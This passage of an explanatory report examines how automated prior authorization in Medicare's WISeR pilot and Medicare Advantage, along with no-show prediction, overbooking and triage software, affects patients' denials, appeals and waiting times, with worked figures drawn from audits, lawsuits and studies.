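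Denying cheap procedures can lose a vendor money, because the vendor pays for every review, including resubmissions. Suppose an injection costs Medicare $500, so that a denial earns the vendor $100, and each review by a clinician costs the vendor $60. After one resubmission, the vendor has lost $20, even if the second denial stands. A vendor thinking only of money would refuse implants and approve injections. Many of the complaints about WISeR concern injections, which suggests that greed does not fully explain them. Incompetence and haste probably explain a good deal.

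A more basic flaw is that the formula measures averted spending rather than averted waste. Medicare saves the same $17,000 whether the stimulator would have been useless or would have let the patient sleep through the night. CMS relies on audits and appeals to distinguish these cases.

### What the released records show

EFF sued in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors' offices. More than 800 further pages followed on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*).

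According to the status reports from the first months, many requests were still unanswered after 72 hours, and one went unanswered for 83 days. EFF opposes how the government is using AI here and chose which pages to highlight, but the reports come from Medicare's contractors.

CMS had noticed the problems early and, according to Hanson, wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March. On 6 February it told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. In March it told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the pilot's guidance.

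Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews, and that it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. Even if the problems were only technical, a patient whose approval has not been sent waits as long as one whose case nobody has opened, and a doctor who receives a blank denial letter does not know what evidence might change the decision.

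The October release contains no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Virtix publicly admitted to procedural problems in the first months and called them a natural part of a pilot.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS had declined to postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". Under the payment formula, a vendor that approves everything earns nothing, so Innovaccer's plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors simply deny as much as they can, at least at the start.

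Universal approval doesn't seem to have spared Ohio's patients the wait, assuming Innovaccer carried out its plan. The company's online portal, due on 5 January, still wasn't working on 5 February, after CMS had granted an extension. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment. In March, doctors' offices were still complaining. One reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that accompanies a decision, while the office cancelled patients' operations. (EFF names Virtix as the vendor that had to submit a corrective plan, whereas Hanson attaches that demand to Innovaccer. CMS may have required one from both.)

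### How many requests did the vendors deny?

The published figures look inconsistent because they measure different things. EFF found that two vendors alone had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix had denied more requests than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to a *Washington Post* report that Medicare Policy Initiative cites.

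The 20,000 figure is for requests, not patients, and one person may account for several because they need more than one procedure or their doctor resubmits a request. Only about 207,500 people across all six states used these services in 2024, so repeat requests probably make up some of the total. The figure is also different from the number of denied claims, because many of these patients will not have had the procedure. It comes from two vendors, and approval rates evidently differed greatly between Virtix and the Texas vendor, Cohere, so multiplying it by three to get a national figure would be a mistake.

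It is also unclear from the Texas percentages whether physicians reviewed requests before or after denials went out. If this was the review that CMS requires before any denial, then the 38% that failed at first were only cases that software or junior staff had set aside, and the denial rate was 16%. If the review came after a denial, then 38% of requests were denied and physicians later reversed more than half of those denials. The second possibility is much worse for patients, because each reversal would have followed a delay.

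Even 16% is higher than the denial rate in Medicare Advantage, where plans often approve more than 90% of requests. But as with eviCore, that comparison mixes different types of care, and CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. The higher denial rate could mean that CMS was right or that the vendors were refusing too much.

### Longer waits and fewer procedures

The most detailed account of delays comes from Washington State. The state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's hospitals reported average waits of 15 to 20 days for an answer and had almost 100 patients waiting for spinal injections.

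Sixteen hospitals in one state, reporting on a programme that takes up their staff's time, are not a representative sample. The report's measurements are also poorly defined. It gives the four to eight weeks as the time to get approval in one place and as the time to complete the procedure in another. It lists a standard "approval time" of three days before WISeR, although most of these procedures needed no approval then. Still, the hospitals' account of long waits agrees with CMS's letters and the contractors' status reports, and neither CMS nor the contractors had a reason to make the pilot look bad.

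Hospitals in the survey said they were increasingly scheduling care by "authorization timing rather than clinical need". A patient in worse pain may therefore wait behind someone whose paperwork cleared first, even though no one decided on that order.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington with severe back pain, waited more than seven weeks for a spinal injection. The vendor denied the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March. While he waited, he couldn't drive or leave the house, and when he tried to pay for the injection himself, the provider refused because it was still contesting the denial. After the injection, he could walk again. Tahir reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who had been getting spinal injections every quarter for years, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one.

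Cases like these show that the pilot can delay helpful care, but not how often it does. They also need to be weighed against cases in which a denial spared a patient a useless operation. Those patients are unlikely to appear in a senator's report, since few of them would know that the operation would have been useless.

A study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* gives a better idea of the overall effect on treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises it in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Over the pilot's first six months, spinal steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the declines.

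The effect on Medicare patients was probably larger than those figures, because the data include people with other insurance, whom the pilot doesn't cover. If, say, half of the injections were for patients in traditional Medicare and nothing changed for the rest, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among Medicare patients.

Levin-Scherz calls all the targeted procedures low-value care but allows that some patients might benefit from them. A count of procedures can't separate those patients from the others. It also lumps together patients whom a vendor refused, patients still waiting in June, and patients whose doctors decided that the paperwork wasn't worth it. A clinician at least looked at the requests that were refused, but nobody judged the need of patients whose doctors skipped the paperwork.

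None of this evidence measures patients' health. To measure it, researchers would have to follow people in the pilot states and in similar states outside the pilot, and compare their pain, mobility, opioid use and later operations. CMS is well placed to do this because it chose the states partly to allow comparisons, and some of the contracts EFF has published are for evaluating the pilot. A separate audit of denied requests against Medicare's criteria would show whether the vendors are refusing care that the programme should cover.

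### Who makes the decision now

The regional contractors that process Medicare's claims still formally approve or deny them. But in May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice launching the WISeR pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, explains that the contractors must follow the vendors' determinations. A patient who wants reasons for a denial therefore has to get them from a company that earns money if the denial stands.

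GAO considered the narrower legal question of whether CMS should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO rejected the health department's argument that the notice was mere guidance, finding that it substantially affects the rights and obligations of patients and those who treat them. GAO didn't address whether the pilot is good policy or whether Medicare may lawfully use AI for prior authorization.

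The ruling did give the pilot's opponents an opening under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress repeal a federal rule through a fast procedure that a Senate minority cannot block. Democrats introduced a repeal resolution within days, but on 16 July the Senate voted 50–46, along party lines, against taking it up (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The resolution would also have needed House approval and the president's signature.

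Opposition to WISeR is less partisan than the vote makes it look. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in September 2025 and again in June 2026. Congress left the first ban out of the spending law it passed in February 2026, and the bill containing the second stalled. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has told Senator Cantwell that excessive delays are unacceptable and that he would work with her office to fix them, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*.

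CMS has considered expanding the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists services the agency might add in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. According to the document, some of these would need urgent decisions. Vendors missed the three-day deadline even though CMS had left urgent care off the first year's list.

As of early December 2026, WISeR is still running under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December. Opponents could attach another ban to the bill that replaces that law. If they fail, they will have another chance after 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress.

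## How does automation hide denials?

Patients can appeal only the refusals they know about, and regulators can spot a bad pattern only if somebody counts the refusals. Insurers were slow and vague long before they had software, but one programming error can now produce hundreds of wrong refusals, and software can make it easier to refuse the same patient again. Federal auditors and economists have documented some of the ways denials are hidden. Others are allegations by patients suing Humana over nH Predict, which a judge summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). The judge had to assume the allegations were true when deciding whether the case could go ahead, and did not rule on whether they are.

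### Refusals that don't look like refusals

An insurer can avoid issuing a denial by leaving a request undecided. The missed deadlines in the WISeR pilot had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it, because a patient has nothing to appeal while a request is pending. *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) measured a milder form of this delay among children and young adults on Medicaid in Pennsylvania. When a plan required prior authorization for a drug for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), patients who eventually got the drug waited 2.4 days longer on average, and others never got it. Patients typically learn about the requirement only when it delays or blocks a prescription. If the doctor decides that the form isn't worth the trouble and prescribes nothing, the patient may never learn about the requirement, and no denial appears in the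 statistics.

An insurer can also ask for more paperwork and refuse the treatment when none arrives, which makes the doctor seem at fault. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) documented this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). One insurer refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence, saying it had too little information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although that information was already in the file.

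The stated reason for a denial may be false in ways that few patients could detect. Another insurer in the same review refused spinal injections because, it said, they exceeded a Medicare limit. The rule it cited had no limit on injections per session, and the patient was within the limit on sessions per year. Someone who looked up the rule could prove that reason wrong, but a patient has nothing to check if the letter describes the care only as "not medically necessary."

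The Humana plaintiffs allege that the company ended coverage based on nH Predict's estimates without disclosing this, and that its employees refused to hand over the software's reports when patients asked for them. If that is true, a patient could argue about her own recovery but could not challenge the prediction by, for example, pointing out that the software had her living situation wrong.

Much simpler rules are often kept secret too. Alpert and Sun describe insurers' approval criteria as typically proprietary, and obtained the ones they studied through public-records requests. A company has a fair reason to keep rivals from copying software it paid to develop, but that doesn't justify withholding from a patient the number of days the software predicted for her.

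### Winning an appeal and losing the care

When a Medicare Advantage plan stops paying for a nursing stay, the patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can restore the coverage. According to plaintiffs suing Humana, the restored coverage may not last, because Humana and naviHealth then request updated records and issue another denial. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, allegedly received seven denials of the same care within 30 days even though she kept winning her appeals, and five more after a later hospital stay.

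Repeated review can be reasonable, because patients recover and someone who needed daily skilled nursing last week may not need it now. But seven denials in 30 days is about one every four days, which leaves little time for a frail person's needs to change. The patient has to overturn every denial to keep her coverage, so the insurer can stop paying if she gives up even once.

The plaintiffs also allege that Humana pays most of the claims that reach an administrative law judge, the third stage of appeal. A patient who has been paid has no reason to continue, so her case ends before the Medicare Appeals Council, the next stage, can examine how Humana used the software.

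The plaintiffs have not yet proved that Humana pays for this reason, but Medicare's rules do give insurers a motive to concede early. If an insurer upholds its denial on a first appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public measure of quality. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises the possibility that insurers reverse denials partly to avoid that risk.

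### A pattern that no patient can see

During the inspector general's 2022 review, an insurer discovered that it had denied a $108 physical therapy claim because its software chose the wrong taxpayer number for the provider, which made the provider appear to be out of network. The insurer paid the claim and reported that the same error might have affected 163 others. It found the error because auditors happened to draw that claim in a random sample. Someone who saw only one of the denials could not have known that a programming mistake caused it.

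CMS is in a better position to find such patterns, but it lacks the data. It collects each insurer's total requests, denials and appeals without a breakdown by type of care. It also audits samples of denials each year, but as of 2022 it did not use these audits to calculate how often insurers were wrong. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect details by plan and service, and expects to require them from all plans in 2027. KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years.

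### How many denials are wrong?

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed.

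It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong. But people who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, or just more determined doctors. Suppose for the moment that every overturned denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right. Let $a$ be the share of denials appealed, $o$ the overturn rate, and $x$ the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

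$$W = ao + (1-a)x$$

With KFF's figures, the share of denials that were wrong is $0.093 + 0.885x$, where $x$ is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The result ranges from 9%, or about 380,000 denials, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, or about four million, if every one was wrong. The overturn rate cannot narrow this range, because nobody re-examined the 3.6 million unappealed denials.

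The inspector general published newer figures on post-acute care in June 2026. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it examined enroll about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). A companion report covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals. The table's last column uses the formula above.

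| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Even these wide ranges assume that each reversal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal, in which case the denial was reasonable at the time. An insurer may also concede a case that it thinks it should win. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports that overturn rates for rehabilitation facilities ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. First reviews may differ in quality, but some of that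 spread probably comes from how readily each insurer concedes.

The 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities is harder to explain away. If missing documents were the main cause, insurers could prevent most of these reversals by asking for the documents before denying care. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care. Even patients who win their appeals get care late. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

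### The "90% error rate"

News stories and social media posts often claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) that the plaintiffs based it on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, which makes it an overturn rate. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If that means 0.2% of patients who were denied coverage, the formula puts the error rate across all denials anywhere from 0.2% to 99.98%.

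The figure also doesn't measure the tool's error, which is the difference between the length of stay it predicts and the time the patient needs. If the tool predicts 17 days for someone who needs 19, the estimate is fairly good, but a denial on day 17 is still wrong. A terrible estimate, such as 17 days for someone who needs 40, does no harm if the staff ignore it. Testing the tool would mean comparing its predictions with the recoveries of patients whose coverage didn't depend on those predictions.

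The 90% figure is believable as an overturn rate. HHS OIG found that naviHealth processed half of requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024 and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. That is good reason to distrust naviHealth's first reviews of admissions. But the lawsuit is about when coverage ends, and UnitedHealth Group says coordinators were no longer using nH Predict for prior authorization by June 2024.

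### Checking denials at random

Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed them, and checking the records. The inspector general did this for the 2022 review, using denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked a sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials against the rules, after removing cases that didn't qualify. Physicians examined the medical records when the answer depended on clinical judgement, and a panel of three had to agree before the auditors counted the care as medically necessary.

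The auditors estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the payment denials were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018 and that the auditors objected to only 33 of 247 denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). AHIP's numbers are compatible with the auditors', because if insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny less than 1% of requests. Across the 15 companies, that still projects to about 85,000 wrongful denials a year. Because the 13% is based on 33 cases out of 247, it could easily be off by four points in either direction.

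The same audit gives the best available measure of how many wrongful denials go uncorrected. Wrongful denials made up 13% of all denials. Those that insurers reversed within three months, mostly after an appeal, made up only 3%, so about three in four wrongful denials still stood when the auditors asked for the files. Every patient in the sample who appealed a wrongful denial won. One of them had endometrial cancer and needed a CT scan to show how far it had spread. She got approval five weeks after the first request.

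Many of the denials the audit counted as wrong followed an insurer's own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and CMS's guidance was then too vague for the auditors to tell whether insurers could do that. Since 2024 a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage plans from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, which may have reduced the error rate. The audit also didn't identify which denials involved software, and the single week it covered was before UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth. The inspector general's 2026 reports can't update the 13% figure because they count appeals instead of re-examining patients' records.

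### Rationing by inconvenience

Few people appeal a refusal they would probably overturn, often because appealing is too much trouble. In 1989, the American psychiatrist Gerald Grumet described health care "rationing through inconvenience" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This is a kind of implicit rationing, in which an insurer can spend less by making care tiresome to get, through forms, phone calls and repeated requests for records, without having to declare that it won't pay.

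Insurers have a respectable case for making a drug inconvenient to prescribe. A doctor who will spend half an hour on a form presumably thinks the drug matters, while one who won't may have a cheaper drug in mind that would work as well. The form also gives the insurer facts about the patient. And a patient who needs the drug can still get it by persisting, which isn't possible if the insurer removes it from the list of covered drugs.

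How persistently doctors and patients pursue approval depends on more than medical need. A large practice with an authorization clerk will send in every form, while a doctor working alone may give up on a request for a patient who needs the drug more. Being sick also makes it harder to chase paperwork. If the insurer owes the care, deterring people from seeking it saves money just as wrongly refusing them does, and leaves less evidence.

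In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) tested whether the savings from requiring authorization for prescription drugs in Medicare are worth it. Medicare randomly assigns many people on low incomes to a drug plan if they don't choose one, and some plans require authorization for a drug that others cover without it. Comparing people assigned to different plans therefore isolates the effect of the requirement. These patients pay almost nothing for their drugs, so price didn't stop them from getting them.

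Requiring prior authorization for a drug reduced its use by 26.9%. About half of the patients who were deterred took a related drug, and the other half took nothing. Across all the drugs that plans restricted between 2007 and 2015, the requirements saved $96 per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. The savings far exceed the paperwork costs, but prior authorization has other drawbacks.

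The patients who took nothing may have lost something valuable, however. The researchers estimated this loss as the amount patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. If the forms deterred only the people who valued the drugs least, the loss was $55.53 per person per year, and the requirements produced a net gain of about $30. If the forms deterred people at random, the loss was $206.60, and the requirements produced a net loss of about $121. The requirements break even when patients lose $86, so the forms have to be quite good at deterring only the patients who value the drugs least. Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues (2023) concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the savings likely exceeded what patients would pay. The 2024 version leaves the question open, and its estimates of the effect on patients' health are too imprecise to settle it.

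Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of need among people with little money. Someone who would pay only $20 for a heart drug may need it but be unable to afford more.

Alpert and Sun have better evidence on whether the forms put off the right people, because they knew the approval criteria and could tell which patients met them. Some Pennsylvania plans required authorization only below or above a certain age, so Alpert and Sun could compare children just on either side of the cutoff. The requirement reduced use of ADHD drugs by 14.7%. A patient who meets the criteria should get the drug once the doctor sends in the form, so any fall in use among these patients comes from the hassle. Alpert and Sun found that hassle explained more of the reduction than screening out patients who didn't qualify. ADHD drugs for children may not be typical, but the result makes it hard to believe that forms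 put off only the patients who would benefit least.

Neither study tested AI. Doctors mostly sent their forms by fax in the years Brot and colleagues examined, and Pennsylvania's plans took requests by phone or fax. Software that fills in forms from the medical record could remove much of the hassle, but it could also lead insurers to require authorization more often. Brot and colleagues found that insurers had mostly restricted expensive drugs with few users, where the savings were large compared with the paperwork, and that extending the requirement to every drug would cost more in paperwork than it saved. But insurers don't pay for the doctor's time, so if software makes their own reviews nearly free, they can profit from requiring authorization for cheap treatments too, much as PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims.

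## Who waits when software books appointments?

Patients in England missed 8 million of 124.5 million hospital outpatient appointments in one year, at an estimated cost of £1.2 billion, according to NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024). People on waiting lists could have used those slots. Many clinics therefore use software to predict who won't come, and they often book a second patient into the same slot, which means one has to wait if both turn up.

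### How a prediction becomes a double booking

A no-show model learns from past appointments. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues built one for MRI scans at the University Hospital of Zurich, described in *From prediction to practice* (2026). It estimates each patient's chance of missing the scan, using the patient's age, occupation and distance from the hospital, how far ahead the appointment was booked, and how often the patient has missed earlier ones.

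A second program, the optimizer, uses these chances to fill the day's slots. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe the usual aim as minimizing a weighted sum, the "schedule cost":

$$C = w_W W + w_I I + w_O O$$

Here $W$ is the patients' total waiting time, $I$ is the clinician's idle time, $O$ is overtime, and the weights set how much a minute of each counts.

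In an invented example, a clinic has two half-hour slots and three patients. X and Y each have a 50% chance of attending, and Z has a 90% chance. The clinic double-books the later slot.

| Schedule | Chance that both patients in the shared slot attend | Expected waiting | Expected idle time | Expected overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z alone, then X and Y together | 25% | 7.5 min | 10.5 min | 7.5 min |
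| Y alone, then X and Z together | 45% | 13.5 min | 16.5 min | 13.5 min |

Booking X and Y together is better on every measure, so the optimizer will choose it whatever the weights are. Z never waits. If X comes, Y has an even chance of being there too, so X has a one in four chance of waiting half an hour.

The weights matter when the clinic decides whether to double-book at all. If it books only Z and X, nobody waits or works late, but it expects 18 minutes of idle time. Adding Y cuts idle time by 7.5 minutes but adds 7.5 minutes each of waiting and overtime. Under the formula, adding Y is worthwhile only if a minute of the clinician's idle time counts for more than a minute of waiting and a minute of overtime combined.

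The best argument for overbooking is that Y gets an appointment, and the formula leaves this out. Research summarised in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that modest overbooking can reduce unmet demand. It also found that, in simulations, policies based on individual predictions did better than overbooking by a fixed percentage.

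Delays also spill over into the next slot. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with five patients in four slots. The two patients least likely to come share a slot, and the third least likely gets the slot right after, where a delay is most likely to reach them. All three are Black, and the two patients with the better slots are not.

### From a missed bus to a longer wait

The model has data on which appointments a patient missed, but usually not on why. For example, a cleaner who loses pay whenever she leaves a shift and depends on an unreliable bus might have missed two of her last four appointments. The model gives her a 50% chance of attending, so the optimizer double-books her slot. This time she arranges a day off and arrives early, but the double-booking makes her wait an extra half hour.

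Only patients who turn up have to wait in an overbooked clinic, so the delays don't fall on those who miss their appointments, though that might seem fairer. A cleaner who has to get back to work before the doctor is free misses the whole visit, even if the delay is only minutes. Shanklin and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which patients who have missed appointments find care harder to get, or stop wanting it.

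Clinics cause some of the absences. In *Nudging New York*, a study of 53,149 visits to community clinics, the strongest predictors of a missed appointment were whether the patient had an assigned provider and how far ahead the appointment was booked. A survey by DrDoctor, which sells no-show prediction to hospitals, found that 29% of patients who wanted to rearrange an appointment couldn't get through by phone, according to Digital Health's *DrDoctor study reveals why patients miss hospital appointments* (2024).

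### The racial gap, and what it costs to close it

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) estimated how standard overbooking affects Black patients in the United States. The study used about 40,000 appointments from a large outpatient clinic on the East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. Black patients made up about 30% of the clinic's patients and had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. When the researchers applied state-of-the-art scheduling methods to this data, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

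That figure is for time in the waiting room, not weeks on a waiting list. It describes the effect the scheduling methods would have on this clinic's patients, but Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) presented it as the effect of an algorithm the clinic was already using, a stronger claim than the study made.

The researchers then tried several corrections, which Shanklin and colleagues compare. The last column shows how much worse each schedule is than the standard one on the combined measure of waiting, idle time and overtime.

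| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| Give every patient the same predicted chance | none | 14% |
| Predict without postcode, employment and similar data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

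Removing social data from the model still leaves a gap in waiting times between racial groups, because a patient's record of missed appointments reflects the same barriers. The most successful correction keeps the predictions and changes only the optimizer's goal. The optimizer minimizes the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, rather than that of all patients, which spreads the bad slots more evenly.

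Harris calls this a "win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). That is slightly too generous, because somebody still has to take the bad slots. Suppose Black patients wait 26 minutes on average and others wait 20. If the clinic equalized the waits without changing the overall average, everyone would wait about 22 minutes. Black patients would wait four minutes less and the others two minutes more, which seems a fair trade.

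The correction also targets group averages, so a white patient with no car and a 50% predicted chance of missing the appointment may still get a shared slot. Minimizing the longest individual waits would help that patient more directly, although it does less to narrow the racial gap.

Going back to human schedulers wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* (Wisniewski and Walker, 2020) reports on callers who requested appointments at 804 American doctors' offices. Staff offered Black and Hispanic callers later dates than white callers with the same insurance. With scheduling software, a clinic can at least change what the software optimizes for and measure the result.

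### Helping the same patients to attend

A clinic that predicts a patient will miss an appointment can offer help instead of a worse slot. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes an American health system that bought a prediction model whose inputs included ethnicity, religion and financial class. For equity reasons, the health system refused to use the model for overbooking and instead tried contacting patients at high risk of missing their appointments.

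The trials that Flagel collects show mostly encouraging results for phone calls. In one American primary care trial, 22.8% of high-risk patients assigned a reminder call missed their appointments, compared with 29.2% of those who weren't. At a health system serving many poor patients, calls reduced missed appointments from 36% to 33% overall and from 42% to 36% among Black patients. The calls narrowed a racial gap, even though they relied on the same sort of prediction that widens one through overbooking. A review that Flagel cites found only three studies of overbooking based on predictions, with very low certainty that it had any effect.

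Phone calls to patients don't always reduce no-shows. In the Zurich trial, McMahon and colleagues randomly assigned MRI patients at high risk of missing their appointments to a call or no call, and added more uncalled patients on days without calls. The no-show rate was 21.9% with calls and 22.0% without. Staff failed to reach 42% of the patients they rang, and the model had become less accurate as the mix of scans changed. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't, but they may have been more likely to attend anyway.

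An independent evaluation of DrDoctor's predictor compared two English hospitals that used it with two that did not. The predictions were accurate, but attendance didn't detectably change, according to the Health Research Authority's *Testing an AI appointment management system*. Staff had called only 80 people, so the evaluation provides little evidence about whether calls would have helped.

Some of these gains may not need prediction. Flagel found no study that directly compared reminders for patients predicted to miss appointments with reminders for everyone. A trial at 14 Israeli hospitals used no prediction, and the best of its eight reworded text messages cut missed appointments from 21.1% to 14.2%.

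Transport and flexible slots address the barriers more directly, but the evidence for them is weaker. Sheffield Children's hospital contacted families whose predicted chance of missing an appointment was at least 85%. Over 13 weeks it arranged taxis, bus tickets or parking for 152 families and moved 129 appointments to better times. NHS England reports five extra attendances a week, about 65 in all, but this estimate is based on a benchmark rather than a control group.

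Deep Medical's software both helps patients attend and overbooks appointments. In a six-month pilot in Essex, it offered evening and weekend slots to people who couldn't easily leave work, and made "back-up bookings" in case patients didn't come. Missed appointments fell by 30%, though the pilot had no control group. The pilot prevented 377 missed appointments, but the hospitals saw 1,910 additional patients, so the back-up bookings probably account for most of the increase. The additional patients benefited, but NHS England doesn't report how long anyone waited when both patients booked for the same slot came.

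### Sorting requests and ordering lists

Other software affects whether a patient waits hours, days or months. In England, patients can ask their general practitioner (GP) for help through an online form. They sent about 2.7 million forms in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026). A practice that opens the forms in order of arrival may not reach an urgent one until the afternoon, and software that flags it could save hours. (Emergency departments use similar scores, with higher stakes.)

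Most published results come from single sites or vendors. Management in Practice, a trade publication, reported that after one practice adopted a tool from the company Rapid Health, the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement and calls at peak hours fell by 47%. Fewer calls should make it easier for people who can't use the online form to get through by phone. But online requests come disproportionately from younger, richer and better-educated patients, so a practice that offers most of its appointments through the form could leave fewer for everyone else.

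Anima's *50 000 requests in 10 weeks*, a vendor's account of ten practices, gives a median response time of 61 minutes for urgent requests. Because Anima's software also sorts requests by urgency, that figure could look excellent even if the software had marked some urgent requests as routine. To find such mistakes, clinicians would have to reread a sample of the requests marked as routine.

Researchers planned a larger study that would give 20 English GP practices an AI sorting system. It would compare delays in urgent care at those practices with delays at 20 others, from a year before the system was introduced to a year after. THIS Institute's *Using AI to help prioritise urgent GP care requests* describes the study's design but gives no results. The lead investigator, Ben Brown, is also a medical director at OneAdvanced, which sells an online consultation system called Patchs. Healthcare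 Today's *Making AI work for GPs and patients* (2026) discloses part of this connection. The comparison practices should limit how much that interest can influence the findings.

*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* (2025) reports that the wait in a Canadian psychiatric clinic's general stream fell from about seven months to two after the clinic introduced AI-assisted triage together with online therapy. Intake calls took about six minutes instead of 45, and therapists spent about 15 minutes instead of an hour on each patient with the mildest needs. Those savings let the same staff treat more people, which reordering a waiting list can't do by itself. Because the evaluation compares the clinic before and after, it can't separate the effect of the triage software from the effects of the online therapy or other changes over the same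 period.

A high place on a list doesn't guarantee an appointment, either. *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients' Follow-up* (2025), a study of orthopaedic follow-up, found that Black patients were the least likely of any group to get an appointment, even among those with private or military insurance. The study pooled patients from before and after the system began and included only 48 Black patients, so it doesn't show that the tiers caused the gap.

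### Why patients can rarely appeal a wait

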